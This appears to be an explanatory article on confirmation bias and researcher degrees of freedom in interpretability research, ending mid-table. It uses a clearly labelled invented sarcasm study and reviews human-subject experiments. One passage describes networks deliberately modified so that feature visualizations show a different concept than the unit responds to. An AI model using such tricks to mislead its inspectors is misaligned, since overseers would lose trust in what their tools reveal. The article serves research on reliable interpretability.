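# Confirmation bias and researcher degrees of freedom in interpretability research

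## The choices in an interpretability study

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside neural networks, the systems behind modern artificial intelligence. Developers design a network's training process, but training produces the mechanisms inside it, and the network can work without anyone understanding them. Researchers therefore examine the trained network, form a hypothesis about what some part of it does, and test that hypothesis. Two human sources of error can affect this work. Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or remembering evidence in ways that favour a belief already held, and researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices an analyst can make between collecting data and reporting a result.

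Psychology and medicine encountered the problems of confirmation bias and researcher degrees of freedom earlier, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields. Interpretability researchers have raised concerns about their own field too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review with contributors from companies and universities, says that conflating hypotheses with conclusions "has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

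### What researchers look at inside a network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before. At every layer, the model has a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. In a small model with 12 layers, each list might contain 768 numbers. Activations are identified by their layer and token position, which is the token's place in the text, such as layer 8, position 5.

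A unit is a single neuron or channel in the network, and its activation is one number. Early work tried to interpret units one at a time and got stuck, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations that the researcher claims represents one concept. A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation (768 in the small model). Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products should measure how strongly the concept is present.

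A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds many features at once by learning to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary of features. The researcher sets how many entries the dictionary has and how few may be active at once, which is called the sparsity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), an experiment on how stable the scores of feature explanations are, the SAEs allowed an average of 160 active entries per token. One SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million entries, yet when its developers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with 10% of its training compute. The SAE's training text also matters. According to Sharkey and colleagues, SAEs trained on ordinary text generally have no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted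 text do.

To build a probe, a researcher chooses a concept and trains a simple classifier on labelled examples to predict it from a network's activations. If the classifier is linear, its weights define a direction in activation space. A successful probe shows only that the activations correlate with the concept, since the network may carry the information without using it.

Researchers intervene on a network's activations to find out what the network uses. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, researchers can copy an activation from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" to the same place in the run on "the capital of France is" and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Ablation deletes an activation, for instance by setting it to zero. Steering changes what the model writes by adding a direction to the activations, h′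 = h + αv, where h is the activation, v the direction and α the strength.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that the researcher claims carries out one behaviour. Researchers often use patching to choose the components, but the choice can be sensitive to how they measure patching's effect. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the ranking of components can flip when an analyst measures the change in probabilities instead of logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities.

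### An invented study of sarcasm

The following study and its results are invented. A researcher claims to have found a direction that represents sarcasm in a 12-layer language model. Each prompt is a short remark, such as "Great, another meeting.", followed by a fixed question about what the speaker means. She can read the direction at any of 3 token positions: the last word of the remark, the full stop that closes it, or the last token of the prompt. She tests the claim on 10 sarcastic and 10 sincere prompts. The direction sorts 15 of the 20 correctly when she reads it at layer 8 and at the full stop.

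To judge a score of 15 out of 20, researchers usually start with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here it would be that the direction has nothing to do with sarcasm and sorts prompts no better than a coin flip. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, and every other assumption behind the test, is true. Twenty coin flips give 15 or more heads about 2.1% of the time, so p = 0.021. They give 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less, so 15 correct is significant but 14 is not. They are supposed to fix this cut-off in advance.

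Even trained people misread the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with over 15,000 participants, including statisticians and teachers of methodology, and found misreadings of this kind in every group. A subtler mistake is to overlook what "every other assumption" includes. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that one of those assumptions is that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. If the sarcasm researcher chose her analyses that way, her 0.021 loses its meaning, and readers cannot tell this from the number.

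A false positive is a finding of an effect where none exists. A worthless direction would pass this test 2.1% of the time, rather than the full 5% that the cut-off permits, because the score is a whole number of prompts. The effect size in this study is how far the accuracy rises above 50%. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect that does exist. According to a primer in *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI*, a paper on brain imaging, power depends essentially on the sample size, the effect size and the cut-off.

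Suppose the direction correctly sorts 70% of such prompts. A test with 20 prompts would reach the 15 correct needed for significance only 42% of the time, while a test with 100 prompts would reach the equivalent threshold of 59 about 99% of the time. The 20-prompt tests that reach significance average about 80% correct, so a researcher who reports only those will report an average effect of about 30 percentage points above chance, when the true effect is 20.

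### From first idea to published figure

The study starts with a researcher's hunch that a model which handles jokes well must keep track of sarcasm somewhere. She first has to decide what counts as sarcasm (choice 1). Exaggerated praise surely does, but dry understatement is arguable. She also has to choose a model (choice 2), and picks one with 12 layers because it takes little compute to run.

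Then she gathers a few hundred labelled sentences from which to compute the direction, and keeps them separate from the 20 test prompts (choice 3). She could use product reviews, social media posts or sentences she writes herself. This choice matters because earlier analyses discussed in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) suggest that the source dataset often explains steering success better than the model does.

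Next she needs a method for computing the direction (choice 4). The simplest subtracts the average activation on sincere sentences from the average on sarcastic ones. Another trains a probe and uses its weights. The two methods can produce directions that differ in how well they detect sarcasm and how strongly they steer the model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions between these two types for truthfulness and for sentiment, which is similar to sarcasm. In every model, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that best changed the model's behaviour. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference of averages, but the advantage depended on the layer and shrank or vanished when the probe and steering used matched texts. A researcher who wants a strong steering result can therefore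 try several legitimate methods to find one.

The token position (choice 5) and the layer (choice 6) are chosen together, and 3 positions times 12 layers make 36 places to read the activation. *EmoRSS* (2026), a study of how emotion in a request leads models to refuse too much, compared probes layer by layer, used the layer that best separated refusal from compliance, and read the activation at the final input position, a choice explained in an appendix. This is a sensible way to search. The sarcasm researcher, though, scores all 36 directions on her 20 test prompts and keeps the best one, layer 8 at the full stop. Her p-value of 0.021 is calculated as if she had picked that one direction beforehand.

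She also decides how many test prompts to write and which to keep (choice 7). Suppose the score had been 14 out of 20 (p = 0.058). On rereading, one of the six misses seems ambiguous to her, and a colleague agrees. Dropping it leaves 14 out of 19, and p falls to 0.032. She may have an excellent reason for dropping it, but she might not have reread the prompts if the first score had been 15, which would already have put p below 0.05.

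She also chooses the metric (choice 8). She counts correct prompts, but she could have compared the average readings of the two groups. She chooses the baseline too (choice 9). Sarcastic remarks tend to be about unpleasant things, so her direction may simply track negative mood. She compares it with a random direction, which is much easier to beat than a direction for negative sentiment. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of steering models away from sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), also compares each vector with random vectors at the same strength. This is a fair way to check that steering in an arbitrary direction doesn't have the same effect, but it doesn't test whether her direction tracks negative mood.

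For a demonstration, she steers the model with her direction and has to choose the strength (choice 10). Too little has no effect, and too much makes the text incoherent. There is no standard value. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used a coefficient of 2,000 on one model and 200 on another for the same set of vectors. She tries several values until the replies sound snide.

The final choices are what the figure shows (choice 11) and what its caption says (choice 12). One panel plots accuracy by layer at the full stop, with a peak at layer 8, and leaves out the other two positions for lack of space. A second panel shows the three funniest steered replies. The caption reads "A sarcasm direction in a language model", though "a direction that sorts 15 of 20 prompts" would have been more precise and about as short.

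### Four sources of a wrong result

Suppose the direction has nothing to do with sarcasm. How could the figure have come about?

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, distinguishes bias from chance variability, which makes some findings false even when the design, data, analysis and presentation are perfect. If the analyst chooses the analysis in advance, the significance cut-off limits these false positives, even in small samples. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry*, a study of electrical brain recordings, reports a false-positive rate of 4.86% for autism comparisons with a sample of 30, about what a 5% cut-off allows. But at that sample size, power was around 10%, and 98.6% of the significant differences were more than five times larger than in the full dataset.

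A faulty method would mislead any analyst, including one with no stake in the answer. If the sarcastic sentences in the researcher's collection happen to be longer than the sincere ones, her direction may measure length. A sceptic who reran her procedure on those sentences would get the same direction, and more test prompts with the same flaw would only make the error look more certain. Sharkey and colleagues cite a real example from 2018, when researchers showed that some gradient-based methods, which trace an output back to the inputs responsible, gave results that did not depend on the model or on the process that generated the data. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) describes a similar problem in comparing early with late layers. Accuracy scores often pool every token the model has to predict, including words, numbers, punctuation marks and spaces,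 and a difference between those tokens can be mistaken for a division of labour between layers.

Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing the 20 scores. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) assume that the vast majority of researchers strive for honesty. They concede that their remedy, fuller disclosure of how a study was done, will not help against deliberate deception.

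Much of the harm from an analyst's choices and expectations comes through the other honest errors. Noise raises the scores of some of the 36 directions and lowers others, so a researcher who keeps the highest-scoring one tends to keep one that benefited from noise. If she has several flawed methods available, she can settle on the one whose flaw happens to favor her view. Her expectations also guide her decisions when nothing else does. She sees a score of 14 as a near miss and rechecks the prompts, but accepts a score of 15 as the answer.

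None of this requires bad faith. Simmons and colleagues attribute it to uncertainty about the best way to make each decision and the desire for a significant result. Nor does it require a financial motive, since Ioannidis also counts belief in a theory and commitment to one's own earlier findings as sources of bias. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) argue that the problem can arise even when a researcher doesn't search through many analyses. She may run only one, a reasonable choice for her data, and still have a problem if different data would have led her to a different but equally reasonable analysis. Gelman and Loken came to regret the popular terms "fishing" and "p-hacking" because a researcher who knows she never went fishing will wrongly conclude that the warning doesn't apply to her.

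## Confirmation bias

When the sarcasm researcher rechecks a score of 14 but accepts a score of 15, she isn't trying to build a case. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological research, treats this lack of intent as fundamental to the concept. Lawyers, by contrast, select evidence knowingly because their job is to argue one side.

People defend beliefs they want to keep, and Nickerson finds good evidence that they also test claims unevenly when they have no stake in the answer. A researcher who would be just as happy to rule out a sarcasm direction as to find one could still look only for evidence that one exists.

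### Search, interpretation and memory

Nickerson's own definition names only search and interpretation, while FORRT's *Confirmation bias*, a glossary entry from a group that promotes open research, adds recall.

Biased search means looking for evidence mainly where one's belief predicts support. In experiments by Mark Snyder and his colleagues, which Nickerson describes, participants prepared to meet a stranger and find out whether the person was an extrovert. They tended to ask questions to which a "yes" would strongly suggest an extrovert, while a "no" would be only weak evidence against it. Participants who had to find out whether the stranger was an introvert likewise favored questions to which a "yes" would strongly suggest an introvert. Extroverts and introverts would answer some of these questions similarly, so participants could easily take the answers as support for whichever idea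 they started with.

In biased interpretation, people with different expectations interpret the same evidence differently. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson also describes, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking an academic test. The group that believed she came from a high socioeconomic background rated her ability above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a low one rated it below.

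People can also misjudge evidence by asking only how well it fits their own hypothesis. The weight of a piece of evidence D depends on the likelihood ratio, p(D|H) / p(D|not H), the probability of seeing D if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the sarcasm researcher steers a model with her direction and the replies sound snide. She estimates that a real sarcasm direction would do this 90% of the time, and feels nearly sure she has found one. But if her direction represents hostility in general, it might produce snide replies 80% of the time. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. If she initially thought these were the only two possible explanations and equally likely, she should now assign sarcasm a probability of about 53%.

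Confirmation bias can also distort what people later remember. When the psychologist Deanna Kuhn asked participants to recall their theories and the evidence she had shown them, they tended to remember the two as fitting together better than they had. Some misremembered the evidence and others their own theory. A researcher who writes up a project from memory runs the same risk, and may report a hypothesis that has shifted to fit the data without her noticing.

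### The 2-4-6 task

The best-known experiment on biased search used a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. His rule was that the three numbers had to be in increasing order.

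Students typically guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up by two. A student with that guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and Wason would say yes each time. To discover her mistake, she had to propose a set that broke her own rule, such as 1, 5, 90, and hear that it fit Wason's.

Only 6 of the 29 students announced the correct rule first. Another 13 announced one wrong rule, 9 announced two or more, and 1 never announced any. The 22 students whose first rule was wrong had tried 3.7 sets on average before announcing it, compared with 8 for the successful six. For 18 of those 22, the reason they gave for their first set reappeared as at least part of the rule. After Wason rejected a rule, the next set still fitted it more than half the time, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

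The psychologist N. E. Wetherick objected in 1962 that one can't tell from the sets alone what a student was trying to do. Someone who proposes 3, 5, 7 may be looking for support for "going up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers". Wason responded with more analysis and experiments, and concluded that some participants understood falsification but many did not.

### When a positive test is a good test

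Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, gave a kinder account of Wason's students. They argued that people follow a positive test strategy: they test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect to find a property, or cases where they know it occurred. A positive test can fail, so using one is different from avoiding bad news. For example, an astrophysicist who thinks that a certain type of star has planets can observe a star of that type and find no planets.

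Whether a positive test can fail depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth, which the tester doesn't know in advance. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "sarcasm", meaning it fires on sarcastic remarks and nothing else. The table shows three ways she could be wrong.

| What the feature really responds to | If she gives it sarcastic remarks | If she gives it other remarks |
|---|---|---|
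| All hostile remarks, including every sarcastic one | It always fires, so she sees no error | It sometimes fires, which exposes the error |
| Only sarcasm about work | It often stays silent, which exposes the error | It never fires, so she sees no error |
| Remarks that open with praise, sincere or sarcastic | It sometimes stays silent, which exposes the error | It sometimes fires, which exposes the error |

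The feature that responds to all hostile remarks is like Wason's 2-4-6 task, which he deliberately designed so that every set of numbers that goes up by two also fits the true rule, that the numbers increase. A guess that is too narrow and lies wholly inside the true rule will pass any number of positive tests, which try cases that fit the guess. If the guess is too broad, only positive tests can expose it, and someone who tested only cases that the guess excludes would be misled.

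So telling researchers to "try to disprove it" is less helpful than it sounds. Klayman and Ha describe a variant of Wason's puzzle in which Tweney and colleagues labelled each set of numbers DAX if it was increasing and MED if it wasn't, instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded far more often, because they treated MED as a rule in its own right and ran positive tests on it too. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) likewise notes that solving the puzzle doesn't strictly require a strategy of disconfirmation. The sarcasm researcher could also use two labels, adding "hostility" beside "sarcasm" and collecting remarks that are hostile but not sarcastic.

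### Precision and recall of a feature label

Researchers labeling an SAE feature often start with its top-activating examples, the texts on which it fires most strongly. This is a positive test, since they check whether the concept is present in cases where the feature fired. It is a reasonable place to start because most features are inactive on most text, so a random sample would contain few cases where the feature fires.

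But the strongest activations may be unlike the rest. Suppose the sarcasm researcher records a feature's activations on 100,000 short remarks, of which 1,000 are sarcastic. She reads the top 20, finds that all of them are sarcastic, such as "Oh great, another meeting," and labels the feature "sarcasm". If she had checked every remark, she would have found the following counts (the numbers are invented).

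| | Sarcastic | Not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Feature is silent | 900 | 98,600 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The feature's precision, the share of its firings that match the label, is 100 / 500, or 20%. Most of the other firings are on sincere remarks such as "Great food, lovely staff". Its recall, the share of sarcastic remarks on which it fires, is 100 / 1,000, or 10%. The feature probably responds to openings with praise, and most strongly when a complaint follows.

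The top 20 activations were all on sarcastic remarks, but they are only 4% of the feature's firings, so the researcher could not tell from them that most firings are on other text. A random sample of 20 firings would have included about 4 sarcastic remarks. The feature is still informative, since sarcasm is 20 times more common among its firings than in the text as a whole. Counting only activations as strong as the top 20 would give a sarcasm detector with perfect precision but only 2% recall.

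The same counts support Klayman and Ha's defence of positive tests. If the researcher tested the feature on one randomly chosen sarcastic remark, it would fail to fire 90% of the time, and she would know at once that something was wrong. If she tested it on random non-sarcastic remarks, it would fire on about 1 in 250. When a concept is rare, checking true examples of it for misses usually exposes a bad label faster than checking everything else for stray firings.

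She could still go wrong in choosing the test texts. Suppose she builds a balanced set of 1,000 sarcastic and 1,000 other remarks. The feature fires on about 100 of the first group and 4 of the second, so its measured precision is 96%, although the feature hasn't changed and its recall is still 10%. Precision depends on how common the concept is in the test texts, so precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. Overall accuracy is also misleading. The feature matches the sarcasm label on 98.7% of the 100,000 remarks, but a detector that never fired would match it on 99%.

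In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested short explanations of what individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, respond to. OpenAI researchers had generated the explanations with GPT-4. Huang and colleagues took each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the texts that refer to some concept, and measured recall to test "all" and precision to test "only". They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model used them to process the concept. Even the explanations that the GPT-4 method scored highest for confidence had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect of the kind described.

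That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the model was small by current standards and much of the field has moved from neurons to SAE features. But the tests are still used. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored explanations by asking a language model to pick out, from a mixture of texts, those that activate the feature. They also scored explanations by the effects of intervening on the feature, and advised against writing explanations from the strongest activations alone. These scores catch many flawed labels that would pass a check of only the top 20 texts, though researchers still have to choose which non-activating texts to include in the mixture.

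### Experiments with people who read explanations

Counting errors in a label doesn't reveal why someone believed it. Several experiments have looked at the people instead.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining an image classifier's predictions in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. One was GradCAM, which lays a heatmap over the image to mark the regions that contributed most to the prediction. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. Kim and colleagues used bird species and hid the species names so that participants could not rely on what they already knew.

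With GradCAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they believed between 53.6% and 62.8% of the wrong predictions about birds. In another task, participants had to choose the correct prediction from four candidates, each shown with its own explanation. Those using GradCAM chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had been right and 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

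Kim and colleagues call the first result confirmation bias. That fits Nickerson's account of people who favor a hypothesis simply because it is the one in front of them, but other causes are possible. Participants may have assumed that a computer is usually right, or may tend to agree with whatever a survey shows them. A comparison group that saw no explanations could have helped to separate these causes, but Kim and colleagues left it out because, without species names, that group would have had nothing to go on. The experiment shows that people accept wrong predictions presented with explanations, but not how much the explanations contribute to that acceptance.

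González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, studied belief bias, the tendency to judge a statement by whether it seems believable instead of by its logic. Their 123 participants read a passage and a question and had to predict which words a model would pick as its answer, even if that answer was wrong. One model was good at the task. González and colleagues had trained the other to follow a silly rule, which was to choose the first occurrence in the passage of the question's last word. Without explanations, participants often answered the question themselves instead of predicting the silly model's answer. They gave the true answer 48% of the time and the model's answer 16% of the time.

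Some participants also saw which words had most influenced the model, as identified by either plain gradients or a refinement called integrated gradients. With the good model, participants did better with integrated gradients (84% against 79%). With the silly model, where common sense was no help, they did better with plain gradients (69% against 58%). Someone who tested only the good model would have recommended integrated gradients, the worse of the two methods for catching a bad model.

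A second experiment, with 48 people, found an even bigger contrast. Participants compared explanations from two models and chose the model they thought would perform better. When one model was clearly bad, they chose correctly 89% of the time with plain gradients and 95% with integrated gradients. When González and colleagues replaced the bad model with a mediocre one, accuracy was still 85% with plain gradients but only 52% with integrated gradients, barely above chance. The reversal in the first experiment depends on one analytic choice that González and colleagues made after looking at the data. They saw accuracy improve after about 15 examples, so they dropped the first 15 of each participant's 35. They published the results with all the examples included in an appendix.

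Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, used saliency maps, which highlight the words that a method scores as most important to a model's answer. They had 136 people judge eight answers each, four right and four wrong, without telling them the proportion. Participants accepted 261 of the 544 wrong answers (48%). This is poor evidence that the explanations misled anyone, because participants who saw no explanation judged the answers about as well as those who did. A more telling result is that participants who trusted the AI more tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.38).

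### From users to researchers

Almost all the participants in these experiments were members of the public paid to judge other people's explanations. Researchers differ from them in ways that could make the bias weaker or stronger. They know more about neural networks, and González and colleagues suggest that engineers might benefit more from integrated gradients than their participants did. Researchers also have more time, and colleagues who will argue with them. But they are usually judging their own ideas, and Nickerson reports that psychologists generally believe bias grows with a personal stake.

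Professional experience doesn't seem to be enough to prevent confirmation bias. In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) ran a field experiment with counselors at a public employment agency in Europe. An algorithm estimated each jobseeker's risk of long-term unemployment, and the counselors could accept or override its estimate. Counselors at three job centers also saw the six factors that contributed most to the estimate, while those at three others did not. Counselors who saw the factors were relatively more confident in the final assessment when those factors matched what they already believed caused unemployment. With only six centers, differences between them could account for some of this, though Wan and colleagues think it unlikely.

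The laboratory experiments also measure only how people interpret evidence, because participants saw examples that somebody else had chosen. An interpretability researcher also decides which texts to run, which activations to read and which results to report, and participants in these experiments made none of those choices. Wason's students did choose their own tests, but they were solving a number puzzle.

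There is little direct evidence of confirmation bias among researchers, and the best of it here is an admission by Pafla and colleagues. Before their study, they looked through the saliency maps their two methods had generated. They considered a map a good explanation when it highlighted the words they would have highlighted themselves, and were "disappointed and frustrated" when it didn't. They recognized this as the same bias they later described in their participants. They had also decided to display only the 15 highest-scoring words in each map, partly to reduce clutter and partly in the hope of making the maps look more human. A map that matches a reader's expectations may still be wrong about the model, and the three researchers could not tell from the map alone whether it was.

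## Seeing patterns in neurons and visualizations

A saliency map explains a single output. Many interpretability researchers want to know what an individual unit responds to across all inputs, and they usually infer this from the inputs that activate it most. These inputs can look as meaningful as a clear saliency map but be an equally poor guide to the network.

### How a unit gets its name

Researchers usually name a unit the way they name an SAE feature, from its top-activating examples. If the top ten or twenty seem to share something, such as dog faces, they name the unit after it. This is a positive test, with the same blind spots as the "sarcasm" label.

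For image networks there is an alternative called feature visualization, which synthesizes an image instead of finding one. The computer starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation, nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Left to itself, this procedure produces noisy images that people can't make sense of. Researchers therefore often look for the image x that maximizes

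a(x) − λR(x)

where a(x) is the unit's activation on the image, R(x) is a penalty for looking unnatural, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The penalty helps the viewer but also changes what the viewer sees. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) reviews several ways of making the images more natural. Some researchers suppress fine detail, or require the image to keep activating the unit when shifted or rotated slightly. Others search only among pictures that an image generator can produce. A generator gives the most realistic results, but nobody can then separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

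Fel and colleagues' own method treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the waves' positions, which matter more for how people recognize objects. The pictures are much clearer, though part of their natural look comes from the photographs rather than the unit. Fel and colleagues also warn that repeated or unimportant elements in a generated image can lead to confirmation bias, so they fade out the areas that mattered least as the image was generated.

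People readily find themes in a unit's top-activating examples, partly because the examples often do resemble each other. Networks tend to give similar inputs similar activations. The examples can also be alike in many ways, such as subject, tone, length, grammar or document type, and readers don't have to say in advance which of these would count. Readers also rarely look at a comparison set, so they don't know how often they would have found a theme in examples unrelated to the unit.

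### An illusion in BERT

The classic example of a misleading pattern comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021), which found that the activations of a single neuron in BERT, an early language model from Google, can seem to encode one simple concept when they encode something far more complex. A researcher who fell for this illusion would have a clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

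Bolukbasi and colleagues report the same illusion for linear combinations of activations, so it can also mislead researchers who study directions instead of individual neurons.

A researcher may correctly see a theme in the sentences that most activate a neuron, but it is a mistake to infer from this alone that the neuron encodes the theme. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the top sentences for a random direction would also share a theme. If they would do so nearly as often, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and finding a theme is almost no evidence that the neuron is more meaningful than the random direction.

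Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. If similar sentences have similar activations, they form clusters, and the sentences farthest along any direction will often come from the same cluster. Those sentences will share a theme whether or not the direction encodes it. Another dataset has different clusters, so the sentences farthest along the same direction share a different theme.

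Researchers who label a neuron or SAE feature from its top examples in one dataset should therefore also check the label against a second dataset and a random direction.

### Can a person predict the unit?

Whether a picture looks meaningful is a matter of opinion, but researchers can score whether it helps someone predict the unit's response to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues in Tübingen, Germany, based an experiment on this idea, reported in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020).

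The study used Inception V1, an image classifier that earlier work on feature visualization had examined closely. In each trial, a participant saw reference images for one unit, some that activated it very strongly and some very weakly. The participant also saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with a popular method that Chris Olah and colleagues had published in 2017.

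In the first experiment, with 10 participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without any references they did little better than chance. With photographs they were also about 3.7 seconds faster and more often very confident when they were right. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to work better than the synthetic references. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic references and 91% with photographs.

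Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the new images were photographs too, but Borowski and colleagues argue that this is the right test because people want to understand what a network does with natural images. Participants who knew about this kind of network did no better than those who didn't, and units that looked especially interpretable gave only slightly higher scores than random ones. Neither difference was significant, but the experiment had so few people and units that it could have missed modest differences.

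The task was deliberately made easy by using two photographs from opposite extremes. Defenders of synthetic images could also say that the task didn't test the main advantage of such images. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so photographs can't show which of the two activates a unit, but a synthetic image might contain only the eye.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) tested that claim in over 12,000 trials with 323 crowdworkers, plus two of the researchers. Participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit, and two copies of it, each with a square patch covering a different part. They had to say which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who knew that the unit responded to dog eyes would choose the copy with the eyes uncovered.

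Synthetic references gave 67–68% accuracy. Photographs, a mixture of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except the crucial region all gave 66–67%. Participants with no references scored 60% by guessing from the photograph alone. Always keeping the main object visible would have scored about 63%, as would always covering the plainer region. References therefore improved accuracy by only 6 to 8 points, and the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over the rest. The two researchers, who had designed the task and were motivated to do well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

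Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original task beyond Inception V1 in a larger study, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people on 767 randomly chosen units in nine image models. People scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images for every model where the study compared the two. Scores with photographs were around 80% for all nine models, but they fell sharply when the researchers made the task harder by using new images from less extreme parts of a unit's activation range. It seems that people can learn to recognize the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to other images.

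### What a synthetic image leaves out

These experiments show that synthetic images help people less than photographs, but not why. This may be partly because a network can process a synthetic image quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks designed to deceive.

Geirhos et al. (2023) added a small circuit to Inception V1. Suppose one unit responds to feathers and another to donuts. The circuit has a classifier that detects whether the input is a photograph or a synthetic image, and a new unit that copies the feather unit for photographs and the donut unit for synthetic images. The new unit then responds to feathers in every photograph, but its visualization shows a donut. The classifier can easily tell the two kinds of image apart because feature visualization starts from noise and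 its images look unlike photographs at every step. When the team applied this method to a whole layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

Ordinary networks contain no such trick, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified Inception V1. They took the synthetic image for each class, such as "cat", and compared the activations it caused in each layer with those caused by cat photographs. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of different classes, such as cats and airplanes, but they became more similar in the last third. This is a serious problem for reading a synthetic image as a picture of how the network recognizes cats. However, the check covered only visualizations of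 the final layer's units, and the prediction experiments show that synthetic images do carry some information about units in the middle layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such images can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation runs from 0 to 1, and you know exactly which image gives 0 and which gives 1. If you guess 0.5 for every other image, you will never be wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong further knowledge of the unit, no method of predicting its activation from those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another unit could have the same two extremes and behave quite differently in between. The proof covers neural networks in general, and even much simpler functions.

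It is a worst-case result, and real units may be better behaved, given the 82% in the first experiment. But a researcher who relies on that is assuming something about the unit that the image can't confirm. Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualization for exploratory work, which generates hypotheses, but not for confirmatory work, which tests them.

### Right answers without understanding

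The prediction experiments also have a weakness. Borowski and colleagues said they were often surprised when participants chose the correct photograph, and didn't know how they had done it. Three participants said the weakly activating reference images were important to their decisions.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a trial that a participant could answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. The weakly activating reference images make it clear that the unit does not respond to corn. One of the two new photographs shows corn, so the participant picks the other.

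To find out how much this mattered, they reran the task for two of the nine models, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. The only change was to replace the strongly activating references with images from the middle of each unit's range, around number 25,000 out of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what activates the unit, so participants should have scored 50% if the task measured only understanding. Participants scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (2,480 trials, 62 people) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials, 46 people). Both results are significantly above chance, and the two models evidently differ in how easily participants can answer by elimination.

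The published scores for the two models were 83% and 80%, which made ResNet-50 look slightly more interpretable. The order reversed when Colin and colleagues measured each model against its own baseline.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
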